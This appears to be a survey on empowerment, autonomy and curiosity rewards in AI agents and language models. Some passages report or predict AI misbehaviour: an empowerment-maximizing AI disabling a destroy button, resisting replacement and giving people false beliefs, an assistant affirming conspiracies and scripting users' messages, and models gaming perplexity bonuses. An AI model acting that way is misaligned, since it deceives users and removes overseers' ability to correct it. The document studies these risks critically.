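| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
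| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The problem is therefore not unique to empowerment. Empowerment did significantly better than goal inference once the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander. The empowerment assistant already assumes that the bystander will move at random, so it gains less by stopping them.

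Some assistants pushed a box towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Others left a trapped bystander in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Disempowerment here is measured against an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes move the box by accident. This is a demanding standard, because an assistant that does nothing for the bystander counts as disempowering them.

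Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original reward had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the others. However, the user reached fewer goals. Somebody has to decide how much the assistant's own user should give up for other people, because an empowerment formula doesn't determine this.

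### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an answer, along with a different measure of power. They start from a long list of goals a person might have. For each goal $g$, they calculate a capability $C_g$, the probability that the person would attain it, reduced for delay. This depends on a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes and what they expect of others. With the setting they favour, a person's power in bits is

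$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

Someone who can choose either of two outcomes with certainty has 1 bit of power, the same as under ordinary empowerment. If a coin flip determines the outcome whatever the person does, ordinary empowerment is zero, but $I$ is −1, because squaring penalizes unreliable results.

When a measure of human power allows for mistakes, offering more options can eventually reduce that power. If a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, five options give 1.8 bits of power and 19 give 2.4, but 100 give only 1.5 because the person usually picks an option they didn't want. Ordinary empowerment would keep rising with the number of options.

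To combine the power of several people, they use

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and ξ determines how strongly the AI avoids inequality. With ξ at 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, it is about −0.1. With ξ at 3, if eight people have 1 bit each, no gain for the other seven can make up for taking one person's only bit. A further formula combines these scores over time and over possible futures, and marks down both lean periods and uncertainty. The AI then tends towards actions with high scores without always taking the very highest, because the measure may be wrong.

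Heitzig and Potham work out what such an AI would do in simple models, though they have not yet run experiments. If people give the wrong order one time in ten, it would typically ask for confirmation once and then obey. It would make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. In most cases it would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, since permanently losing its help would leave them with less power. The last prediction is worrying because an AI with a mistaken model of human power would resist replacement for the same reason.

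They also predict that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another. If everyone would gain from cooperating but nobody trusts the rest, the AI could raise everyone's power by exaggerating how trustworthy people are. They suggest a penalty for misleading people in this way. The list of goals is another difficulty, because a designer who enters "own a scarf" once for each of 32 colours and "vote" only once makes scarves a large part of human power.

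### Autonomy and the number of options

Autonomy, or living by one's own values, requires options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz held that it also requires certain mental abilities and independence from coercion and manipulation, and that the options must be adequate. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, who can decide only when to eat or sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A remote control that let him choose which of 32 pictures to display would give him 5 bits of empowerment but hardly any more autonomy.

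The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, whose work inspired Heitzig and Potham's measure, objected to measuring freedom by counting options for a similar reason. A choice among three things a person finds dreadful offers less freedom than a choice among three they find excellent. Sen's capability approach instead asks what people are able to do and be, out of the things they have reason to value. Heitzig and Potham measure what people are able to do without considering whether they have reason to value it, because they do not want an AI deciding which goals are worthwhile. This precaution is understandable, but it leaves their AI with no basis for explaining why voting matters more than scarves.

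Who removes an option, and why, can matter more than how many are left. Suppose someone has eight things they could do this afternoon, and an assistant removes one. Their empowerment falls from 3 bits to 2.81 in each of the following cases. If the person is a gambler who asked the assistant to block a betting site, the block carries out their own decision. Gerald Dworkin made this point about Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. If a hiker knows the risks of a cliff path and loves the view, closing the path overrides their decision. If the assistant fences off a pond to protect a toddler, it overrides no considered decision, and the fence protects the child's chance to make many later.

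Looking further ahead does not solve this. Suppose the assistant adds up the hiker's empowerment over 10,000 more days at 3 bits a day. Death would remove 30,000 bits, while closing the path for an afternoon would remove only 0.19, so the assistant would close it if the walk carried a risk of death above about one in 156,000. An assistant that followed this calculation would be extremely protective. It would also stop the gambler from giving up betting for religious reasons, if quitting had no effect on what else they could do later.

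Maximizing a person's options works better than inferring their goals when their preferences are adaptive, meaning that they have adjusted their wants to what they can get. Sen warned that people who have been deprived for a long time may say they are content. If a woman whose family never let her study says she doesn't want to, an assistant that learns her goals from her behaviour may leave things as they are, while one that maximizes her options has a reason to help her enrol. But the second assistant would press the same offer on someone who had studied for years and happily given it up. To tell the two people apart, it would have to know how each preference arose and, as the philosopher John Christman proposed, whether the person would reject it if they understood that history.

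Manipulation can leave all of a person's options in place. An assistant might persuade someone to drop their friends without changing their phone, contacts or free evenings. Heitzig and Potham's measure would register some kinds of deception, because a person with false beliefs about what their actions do will attain fewer goals. But the measure sums over all the goals a person might have, so it does not change if an assistant replaces one of those goals with another that is equally easy to attain.

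An assistant that cared about autonomy would therefore have to avoid interfering with people's values as well as their options, and tell them the truth even when a falsehood would help them get more done. It would accept limits that people choose for themselves and be very reluctant to impose any on a competent adult. Doing all this would require much of the guessing about people's minds that the proposal was meant to avoid.

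### What an option count would leave out of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and in a check, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

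Severe cases were rare. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, estimates that severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgments in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, Claude confirmed that a user was the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote out full romantic messages and told users when to send them, and users came back for more. Some later regretted sending the messages and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

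These users could still have written their own messages or sent none, so an option count would show no loss, and might even show a gain because they also had a fluent draft. Effective empowerment might fall if someone sent every draft unchanged, because the outcome would depend on Claude's words rather than their own. But it could fall just as much when a busy person lets an assistant fill in a routine form, which Sharma and colleagues would not call disempowering unless the result conflicted with the person's values.

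Their own definition has the opposite gap, because it counts a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on their own values as empowered, however few options they have. An assistant could satisfy this definition while helping to keep the prisoner locked up, so the definition would still need a measure of options alongside it.

Asking users what they like would not fill either gap. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. Approval fell below average once users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts, but it stayed high among people who had acted on false beliefs. Anthropic also notes that users generally asked for these judgments and scripts, so Claude was not overriding their wishes. An assistant that leaves every option open, including the option to hand over one's judgment, would do nothing to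 prevent this kind of disempowerment.

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested for six kinds of behaviour that might. They gave 25 language models, the newest of them from 2025, 500 simulated requests for each kind, and another model marked the answers. The last column of this table considers how each behaviour would affect a count of what the user can do next:

| Behaviour | Average score | Effect on the user's options |
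|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | 24.2% | None |
| Avoids steering the user towards other values | 42.1% | None |
| Corrects misinformation | 39.6% | None |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | 39.2% | Removes the option of delegating them |
| Encourages learning | 33.5% | None now, but may add some later |
| Maintains social boundaries | 33.0% | Removes a relationship the user asked for |

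An assistant trained only to maximize immediate options would have no reason to learn any of these behaviours, and some reason to avoid two of them. The benchmark also shows that models can do well on some of the behaviours and poorly on others. Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the lowest score of any developer for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. The tests for that behaviour used deliberately odd values, such as caring more about palindromes than money, so they may not show how a model treats someone's religion or politics.

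Whether an answer supports agency is also partly a matter of opinion. When 468 people marked a sample of the answers, their average marks agreed moderately with the model's, but individuals often disagreed with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to train models to maximize these scores. A model that answered every request with a question would score well on the first row of the table but would help its users get very little done.

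## Built-in bonuses and learned exploration as basic and derived appetites

In most of the agents described so far, a designer wrote a formula that rewards exploring. Alternatively, a computer can try many reward functions and keep the one with the best results, which may reward exploration. An agent can also learn to explore without being rewarded for exploring itself, by practising on many tasks until it learns that exploring early brings more reward later.

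All these kinds of exploration come from something else, but a desire can be derived either in its history or in the agent's motives. A dog's hunger is derived in its history, because natural selection favoured animals that ate enough to survive and breed, but the dog does not eat in order to have puppies. An instrumental desire, such as the wish to grind coffee beans, is derived in a person's motives. An intrinsic desire is basic because it is not derived in this second sense, whatever its history.

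### Choosing a reward by its results

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward an agent learns from and the measure by which a designer judges the agent, which they call fitness. They define the best reward function as

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\,[F(h)]$$

The designer scores a reward function $r$ by putting an agent that learns from it into a randomly chosen environment, $E$. The agent's history, $h$, is its whole life there, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The best reward function is the one with the highest average fitness. One candidate rewards fitness itself, so the best reward function does at least as well as that candidate, and Singh and colleagues found that it can do much better.

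In their first experiment, fitness was the number of meals an agent ate. The agent lived on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning numbers to combinations of being hungry or full and having the boxes open or shut.

In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten and −0.05 for most hungry moments, but only −0.01 if a box had just opened. The agent therefore learned to find and open boxes while they were still empty, and was ready when the food arrived. Some other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents spent too little time eating.

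The second experiment used a simulated bird that looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. The bird could detect a worm only on its own square, and whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. Its world model took no account of where it had already looked, so it kept expecting food where it had found food before. The best reward function was

$$r = 0.147\,\phi_{\text{eat}} + 0.989\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

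where $\phi_{\text{eat}}$ is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action on the same square. An action it has not taken for 100 steps is worth 0.98, more than six times as much as a worm.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 60.5 |
| Eating and neglected actions | 408.7 |

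The reward for neglected actions recovers with time, so it is closer to an appetite than a lifetime visit count is. It is in the formula only because it helps the bird get worms, but the bird does not have to connect the reward with worms. The bird is rewarded for a neglected action whether or not there is a worm nearby, so if the reward gives it a desire to explore, that desire is basic. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis take the same view of animals' urge to explore, which they attribute to evolution.

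How much the extra reward helps depends on the bird's limitations. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked, and could plan with that knowledge, would search well even if worms were its only reward. Singh and colleagues therefore say that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. They cite a similar argument by Samuelson and Swinkels about people. If people fully understood how the world works, evolution could have given them only the desire to have as many descendants as possible. Because they don't, it helps if they also want food and sex.

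### Rewards that a computer designed

Trying reward functions one at a time works only when they are simple. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) used a neural network as the reward function and trained it over many agents' lives. Only this network carries over from one life to the next. Each agent starts with a random policy and learns only from the network's rewards. The network receives the agent's whole history, including its extrinsic rewards, and is trained to increase the extrinsic reward agents collect over their lives.

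In one task, the agent spent 200 episodes in a set of rooms with an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout. The trained network rewarded the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and then for returning to it. A count bonus or Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward kept drawing agents elsewhere after they had found the goal.

In another task, object A was worth anything from −1 to 1, B was never worth more than 0, and C was worth between 0 and 0.5. The network discouraged visits to B from the start and encouraged each new agent to try A and C once, then stick with the better one. When A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the network began to penalize the agent's usual choice shortly before each swap, which made the agent quicker to switch.

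While the reward for this exploration lasts, it is as basic as any other reward the agent receives, even though the exploration ends when it stops being useful. The reward network makes this adjustment, and the policy learns from whatever reward it receives, so the agent need not be exploring as a means to something else. Similarly, a bird's urge to build nests can end with the breeding season even if the bird never thought of nests as a means to having chicks.

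*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) trains a reward function by treating it as a second agent whose actions are the rewards it gives.

In *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020) generated about 52,000 short programs of up to seven operations each, to search for one that rewards exploration well. They tested half of them in a simple grid world, scoring each by how many different squares an agent visited. The winner, which they call FAST, trains a network to predict the agent's action from the observation that follows it. The reward is large when the network's predictions for the observations before and after a move differ. Roughly, the agent is rewarded for moving between situations where it tends to act differently. If that reward produced a desire, we would have no everyday word for what the agent wanted.

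On two simulated walking and hopping robots, the 16 best programs did about as well as three published curiosity rewards. A separate search, scored by performance in a lunar-landing game, looked for the best way to combine an intrinsic reward, $i$, with an extrinsic reward, $r$. After $t$ steps of a life lasting $T$ steps, the agent receives

$$\hat{r} = \frac{(1 + i - t/T)\,i + (t/T)\,r}{1 + i}$$

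If $i$ is 0.1 and $r$ is 1, this comes to 0.1 at the start of life, 0.51 halfway through and 0.92 at the end. The formula fits Alet and colleagues' suggestion that evolution produced curiosity because exploring early in life leads to experiences that bring benefits later. The search that produced FAST is weaker evidence for that suggestion, because the researchers selected programs that made agents explore, without selecting for any later benefit.

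### Exploring because it pays later

An agent can also learn to explore without any reward for exploring. In meta-reinforcement learning, it practises on many related tasks and learns how to learn each new one. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one step to the next. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs, and an ordinary algorithm adjusted its weights to increase its total reward. After the researchers froze the weights, the network could still learn about a new task, because its observations changed its memory and therefore its next choice.

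The simplest tasks of this kind are bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between slot machines. Suppose machine A always pays 0.6. Machine B either pays 1 every time or never pays, and both are equally likely. An agent with $n$ pulls left earns $0.6n$ if it uses only A. If it tries B first, half the time it earns $n$. The other half, it earns nothing on the first pull and then switches to A, for a total of $0.6(n-1)$. The average is $0.8n - 0.3$.

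| Pulls left | Using only A | Trying B first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

Training on the total over ten pulls therefore favours policies that try B, even though B is the worse choice for a single pull. Wang and colleagues trained their network on 20,000 pairs of machines with random payout probabilities, giving it 100 pulls on each pair. On new pairs, with its weights frozen, the network did better than two standard exploration methods but not as well as the best known strategy.

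In another of their tasks, an agent gave up immediate reward for information. Of ten machines, nine paid 1 and one paid 5. An eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which machine paid 5. Over five pulls, an agent that used the eleventh machine first could expect to earn 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, compared with an average of 11 from trying the other ten one by one. The trained network used the eleventh machine once and then the one that paid 5, although any of the ten had a higher expected payout on the first pull.

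Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, applied the same idea to tasks that last several episodes, with the network keeping its memory from one episode to the next. Training counts the reward from all the episodes together, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this rewards exploring as quickly as possible at the start. In small random environments, the network averaged 156.2 points over 10 episodes, against 150.2 for the best human-designed method. Over 100 episodes it fell behind, with 1,913.7 against 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think it did well in the short tasks because it stopped exploring sooner. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a perfectly trained network would match the best possible balance between exploring and earning reward.

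The approach also works with language models. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) describes LaMer, which trains a language-model agent across several attempts at a task and has it reflect on the feedback between attempts. It outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% in the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, 14% in *Minesweeper* and 19% on a simulated shopping site.

### When exploring can no longer pay

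Removing the later payoff helps show whether an agent explores only as a means to reward. On the last pull, the agent can no longer use what it learns about machine B, so an agent that explores only to earn more should choose A. An agent that receives a bonus of 0.2 for trying something new should still choose B, because the bonus raises B's value to 0.7.

An agent that chooses B on the last pull might instead have a habit of trying new machines first. The network with eleven machines always had five pulls, so always starting with the eleventh would have worked well. Because the network also received the number of the current pull as an input, researchers could start a game at pull five and see whether it still gave up reward for information it could not use.

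Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, removed the payoff during training instead. Their agents chose among three machines that changed after a random number of pulls. The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0 and an agent that already knows the best machine is 1.

| Average pulls before the machines change | Score |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 |
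| 10 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.04 |

Cutting the agent's memory from 1,024 tokens to 32 also brought the score down to about zero. These scores do not establish Rentschler and Roberts's conclusion that exploration disappears without recurring tasks or memory. If the machines change after every pull, no agent can do better than chance on average, however much it explores. An agent without enough memory could try every machine and be unable to use what it found. To show that exploration had stopped, Rentschler and Roberts would need to report which machines the agents chose.

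Another result complicates the idea that learned exploration is always a means to later reward. When Rentschler and Roberts trained agents to value only the reward from the current pull, the agents still explored the slot machines about as successfully. Their choices varied at first and became more consistent with experience. The researchers think the agents chose each machine roughly as often as it seemed likely to be best. This produces useful information, but the agents were not trained to seek it for later use. In a grid world, however, where finding the goal takes several steps, ignoring later episodes reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

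Changing the training conditions mainly tests whether exploration is derived in origin, meaning that it was learned because it led to reward. Whether a finished agent's motive to explore is also derived is a separate question, since training for later reward might produce a network that values information for its own sake. Natural selection seems to have produced such a motive in rats, which explore even when they are neither hungry nor thirsty. A network that kept giving up reward for useless information, in unfamiliar tasks and by different means, would be a good candidate for having a basic desire that nobody built in.

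### Shaping rewards and fading bonuses

Some added rewards speed up learning without changing what it is best to do. The standard method, potential-based shaping, gives every state a number called its potential, $\Phi$, and adds this reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount on later reward. Suppose γ is 1, the start of a maze has a potential of 1 and the junction has a potential of 2. The agent earns 1 by moving to the junction and loses 1 by moving back, so it gains nothing by going back and forth. Over a whole episode, the potentials of the states between the first and last cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, every route from the start earns the same total shaping reward, −1, so shaping doesn't change which route is best.

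An ordinary novelty bonus does not cancel in this way. An agent that earns 0.1 for each new square keeps the 0.5 it earns from a detour through five of them. To turn the bonus into a shaping reward, the designer would have to subtract the whole amount at the end of the episode.

Singh and colleagues cite a proof that shaping is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates, which further learning gradually corrects. This is a good reason to think that shaping doesn't add a new end. Two agents could learn and behave identically, one with a shaping reward and the other with higher initial estimates, and it would be odd if only the first had an extra desire. A defender of Schroeder's theory could reply that only the first agent represents progress towards the junction as a reward. But that reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one complete route to another, so at most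 it resembles encouragement along the way.

Shaping would not have worked well in Singh and colleagues' experiments. A shaping reward for opening boxes could have lost its effect before the boxes contained any food. The best policy according to the bird's faulty world model was a bad one, and shaping would have left that policy in place.

A bonus that fades on a schedule is different, because it can change which action is best while it lasts. An agent with Alet and colleagues' formula should give up points for novelty early in its life, but not later. If a bonus can produce a desire at all, this one produces a desire that is temporary but still real, like a child's passion for dinosaurs.

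### Which reward is worth building in

The value of an exploration reward depends on the agent's environment. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated environments of 100 states, arranged in rooms and corridors. Some environments had a "sink" room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, which the paper compares to scrolling on a phone. Others had a room with many exits, like an airport, or a room where actions had random results.

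Agents seeking novelty did best in worlds with a sink, because they preferred rarely visited states. Agents seeking information gain tried every action, and many of those actions led back to the sink. In worlds with many branching paths, however, trying every action was an advantage, and novelty-seeking agents tended to miss whole branches. The researchers also hid a prize in the worlds to see which agents reached it soonest:

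| When the prize appeared | What the agent knew | Best single reward on average |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Nothing | Information gain |
| After 2,000 steps | Where the prize was | Information gain |
| After 2,000 steps | Nothing | Novelty |

The last row supports building in a reward that persists. Once an agent seeking information gain knows its world well, that gain falls to zero and it moves almost at random, while an agent seeking novelty keeps returning to neglected places, so it finds changes. A reward of three parts information gain to one part novelty came close to the best result in all three situations, across 135 kinds of world.

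Agents seeking empowerment explored badly, as did the one in Mantiuk and colleagues' grid, because actions they had not tried seemed uncontrollable. Those given an accurate world model spent most of their time in the room with many exits. All the agents had perfect memories and planned efficiently, so the ranking might be different for animals.

The study compares built-in rewards with one another but not with learned exploration. Zheng and colleagues made that comparison. Duan and colleagues' method did better than the learned reward because its policy could already search when each new life began. But when the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, the policy did badly, while a new agent could still learn from the reward where to go. An inherited appetite for exploring may have a similar advantage in animals, whose young have to learn to use growing bodies in places their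 ancestors never saw.

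## Whether language-model agents are curious

Most of the curious agents described so far learned a game or a maze from scratch. A language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of text before developers train it further by reinforcement learning. The curiosity bonuses that researchers use to train language models mostly reward a model for what it writes rather than for what it finds out.

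### Rewarding unusual answers

In one common kind of training, a model attempts maths problems and earns a reward when a program confirms that its final answer is right. Models tend to settle early on one way of answering and stop trying others. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, looked for a bonus that would prevent this. They first tried counting how often the model had given each kind of answer, but their method put most answers in the same few groups, so the counts could not pick out new ones. They then used the model's own probabilities. For an answer of $T$ tokens, $o_1$ to $o_T$, to a question $q$, they calculate

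$$B = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

where π is the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. This is the average surprisal of the tokens, and the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity. The total reward is

$$\tilde{r} = r + \omega_t \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for correctness, α scales the bonus, κ limits its size and $\omega_t$ is a weight that falls during training. Suppose $r$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, α and $\omega_t$ are 1, and κ is 2. If the model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.9, the average surprisal is 0.15 bits. With a probability of 0.5 for each token, the average is 1 bit, and the limit cuts the bonus to 0.5.

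| Answer | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|
| Right, expected | 1.15 |
| Right, unusual | 1.5 |
| Wrong, expected | −0.85 |
| Wrong, unusual | −0.5 |

The bonus favours unusual right answers and penalizes confident mistakes more than less confident ones. In ordinary training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. With the bonus, it stayed more confident in its right answers.

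On four sets of maths problems, the bonus raised a small model's average score from 48.2% to 50.6%. The gain depended on removing the bonus partway through. When Dai and colleagues kept it at full strength throughout, the average was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus.

A second bonus uses several estimators that predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. Each estimator learns from a different sample of the model's attempts, and the model receives the bonus where the estimators' predictions differ. The average score was 46.5% without this bonus, 46.6% with two estimators and 48.6% with sixteen.

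### What the model explores

A maze can surprise an agent because the agent does not control what it will see. When a language model writes an answer, each new state is the text so far plus the token it has chosen, so the only thing it does not control is whether the answer is right. Averaged over many answers, the perplexity bonus is roughly the entropy of the model's own choices, not a measure of its surprise about whether the answer is right. The maximum occupancy principle rewards the same entropy when it gives no weight to the results of those choices.

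If a perplexity bonus did give a model a desire, it would be to write what the model usually would not. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), points out that a model can raise this kind of bonus by writing incoherently. The limit on the bonus and the reward for correct answers reduce the incentive to do so, but the bonus still does not measure discovery.

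The disagreement bonus is closer to curiosity. It concerns a prediction about something outside the text, the checker's verdict, and it shrank as the estimators gained experience during training. But the estimators learn to predict the model's score, so a model that pursued this bonus would be finding out which answers earn points.

Other methods reward prediction error or rarity over a whole line of reasoning. INTUITOR, by contrast, rewards the model only for being certain of its answer. The survey found no study that compared these methods on the same problems, so it is unclear which signal helps most.

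### Five commitments

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that researchers should stop calling such methods curious. Schmidhuber, whose early curious agents rewarded prediction error and learning progress, is one of the authors. They draw five requirements, which they call commitments, from that tradition, and propose behavioural tests for the first four:

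| Commitment | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Get a prediction before each action and compare it with the result |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the task, because of what it observes | See whether errors on new cases fall more than for an agent that did not get the observations |
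| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for how much they should improve its predictions | Offer two actions that are equally useful for the task, and see whether it prefers the more informative one until researchers remove its intrinsic reward |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations have gone | Clear the recent text but not the agent's stored memory, then clear both |
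| Choose what to investigate | Set its own questions | None |

An agent that meets the first four is curious about a subject somebody has given it. The fifth is needed only for open-ended curiosity.

They illustrate the difference with two agents studying a new material. One generates various hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its notes. The other works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that would best distinguish the hypotheses, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. In their view, current language-model agents are like the first. These agents vary what they try by sampling from a model that stays the same, so they explore at random.

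Amayuelas and colleagues extend the criticism to agents with memory. Voyager, for example, builds a library of programs that have worked, but it never scores its predictions about the environment, so it cannot choose actions in order to improve them. Systems that search for scientific discoveries, such as AlphaEvolve, can do impressive work but do not meet the fifth commitment, because people decide what counts as a better result.

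The fourth commitment, retention, seems too strict a condition for curiosity. Someone with severe amnesia who hears a knock and wonders who is at the door is curious, even if they forget the visitor within an hour. Retention is important for an agent meant to accumulate knowledge, but the third commitment is much more central to whether the agent is curious.

### Learning without changing the weights

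One reply is that language models do learn while they work. Suppose an agent enters a date into an unfamiliar program and reads in an error message that the year must come first. From then on, it can predict which dates the program will accept. Its weights haven't changed, but the observation has improved its predictions. Researchers call this in-context learning because it depends on the text in the model's context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at once.

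Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can satisfy the first two commitments but argue that it does not satisfy the other two by itself. The agent entered the date to get its task done, not to learn about the program, and the improvement disappears when the error message drops out of the context window.

An agent can easily get around the second half of this answer by writing what it has learned in a file and reading the file later. They agree that a system with a memory could meet all the commitments, though they expect lasting, large-scale learning may need changes to the weights.

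The first half is stronger, but it depends on how an agent behaves, not on whether its weights are fixed. The network that used the eleventh slot machine to find out which of the others paid most also had frozen weights, and its exploration was far from random. A fixed rule for turning a history into an action can include choosing actions that would resolve an uncertainty. For systems whose workings researchers cannot inspect, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend saying only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, which is more defensible than their general claim that current agents explore at random.

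### Rewarding what a model learns from its context

In-context learning might also provide a reward for curiosity. Elmoznino and colleagues used one network to make predictions from its context and trained a second, the policy, to collect observations that improve those predictions. They proved that when the current state affects what happens next, no such reward can match information gain in every environment, and they illustrated the failure with a reward they designed.

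One method scores an observation by hiding it from the predicting network and measuring how much worse the network predicts the rest of the episode. Suppose an agent knows a maze perfectly, but the floor is slippery and it is equally likely to land on either of two squares. When it sees where it has landed, it learns nothing new about how the maze works, but it can better predict the next square, because each of the two leads somewhere different. The agent earns 1 bit for every slip, so it has a reason to keep slipping, much as an agent rewarded for surprisal has a reason to keep tossing a coin.

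This false reward disappears in a series of experiments where no result depends on the one before. The remaining error makes the reward too low, because the agent gets no credit for learning something that never helps with a later prediction in the same episode. This error shrinks to zero as episodes get longer.

Separate experiments also make it possible to calculate ordinary learning progress. The predicting network receives the result of an action and then predicts what would happen if the agent repeated that action. This does not work in a maze, because the agent has moved and the same action would now lead somewhere else.

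When the task was to choose where to measure an unknown function, policies trained on either reward did as well as one rewarded directly for how accurately the function could be predicted afterwards. Both rewards also remained effective in noisy versions of *Mastermind* and of a game about combining stones and potions, while surprisal did not.

These results leave open whether a language-model agent can be curious in a changing environment. They rule out measuring information gain perfectly from a limited number of predictions, but an imperfect reward can still train an agent to explore well. The positive results come from small networks trained for each task. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large general-purpose models often give poorly calibrated probabilities, which would make the rewards less reliable.

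### A system that comes close

Amayuelas and colleagues regard *WorldLLM* (2025) as an example of the first four commitments. The system keeps hypotheses, written in ordinary language, about how its environment responds to actions. It revises them in light of what happens, without changing the language model's weights. It receives no extrinsic reward and chooses its actions using only intrinsic rewards calculated from the hypotheses.

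Prediction error worked best as a reward. Rewarding learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate. WorldLLM has a much better claim to curiosity than a model with a perplexity bonus, but its most successful version is rewarded for finding failed predictions, whether or not it can learn from them. People also specified the range of hypotheses it could consider, so it does not meet the fifth commitment.

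AutoDiscovery, another of their examples, is closer to the accounts that tie curiosity to a question. It prompts a language model for its degree of belief in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and rewards the search for large changes in that belief. It chooses which hypotheses to pursue, but only within datasets that people supply.

### Agents that overlook the answer

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether ordinary agents follow up useful things they did not expect to find. They put a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it. In some tasks it was a file called "solution" in the agent's working folder. In others, the help page listed a command and explained that it would return the complete solution. The table gives the ranges for three models:

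| Tasks | Runs in which the solution appeared | Runs in which the agent opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Everyday apps (AppWorld) | Over 90% | Up to 6% |

One model, gpt-oss-120b, saw the description of the command in 97.5% of its AppWorld runs and used it in 0.5%.

The agents might have ignored the solution because they suspected a trap or thought that using it would be cheating. Engländer and colleagues had another language model read the agents' reasoning after each sighting, and it found no case in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion. The reasoning usually did not mention the solution. This makes deliberate avoidance less likely, although a model's written reasoning may omit something that affected its choice. The agents were able to use the solution,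 since they solved many more tasks when their instructions included it.

On the command-line tasks, giving gpt-oss-120b more time to reason raised its use of the solution from 11% of runs to 37%. Adding a file editor to the basic command line made agents better at repairing software but less likely to look at a solution they had seen, perhaps because they went straight to editing. Training on a narrow range of tasks also reduced their use of solutions. Three attempts to train agents to take more notice, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared during a task, did not help.

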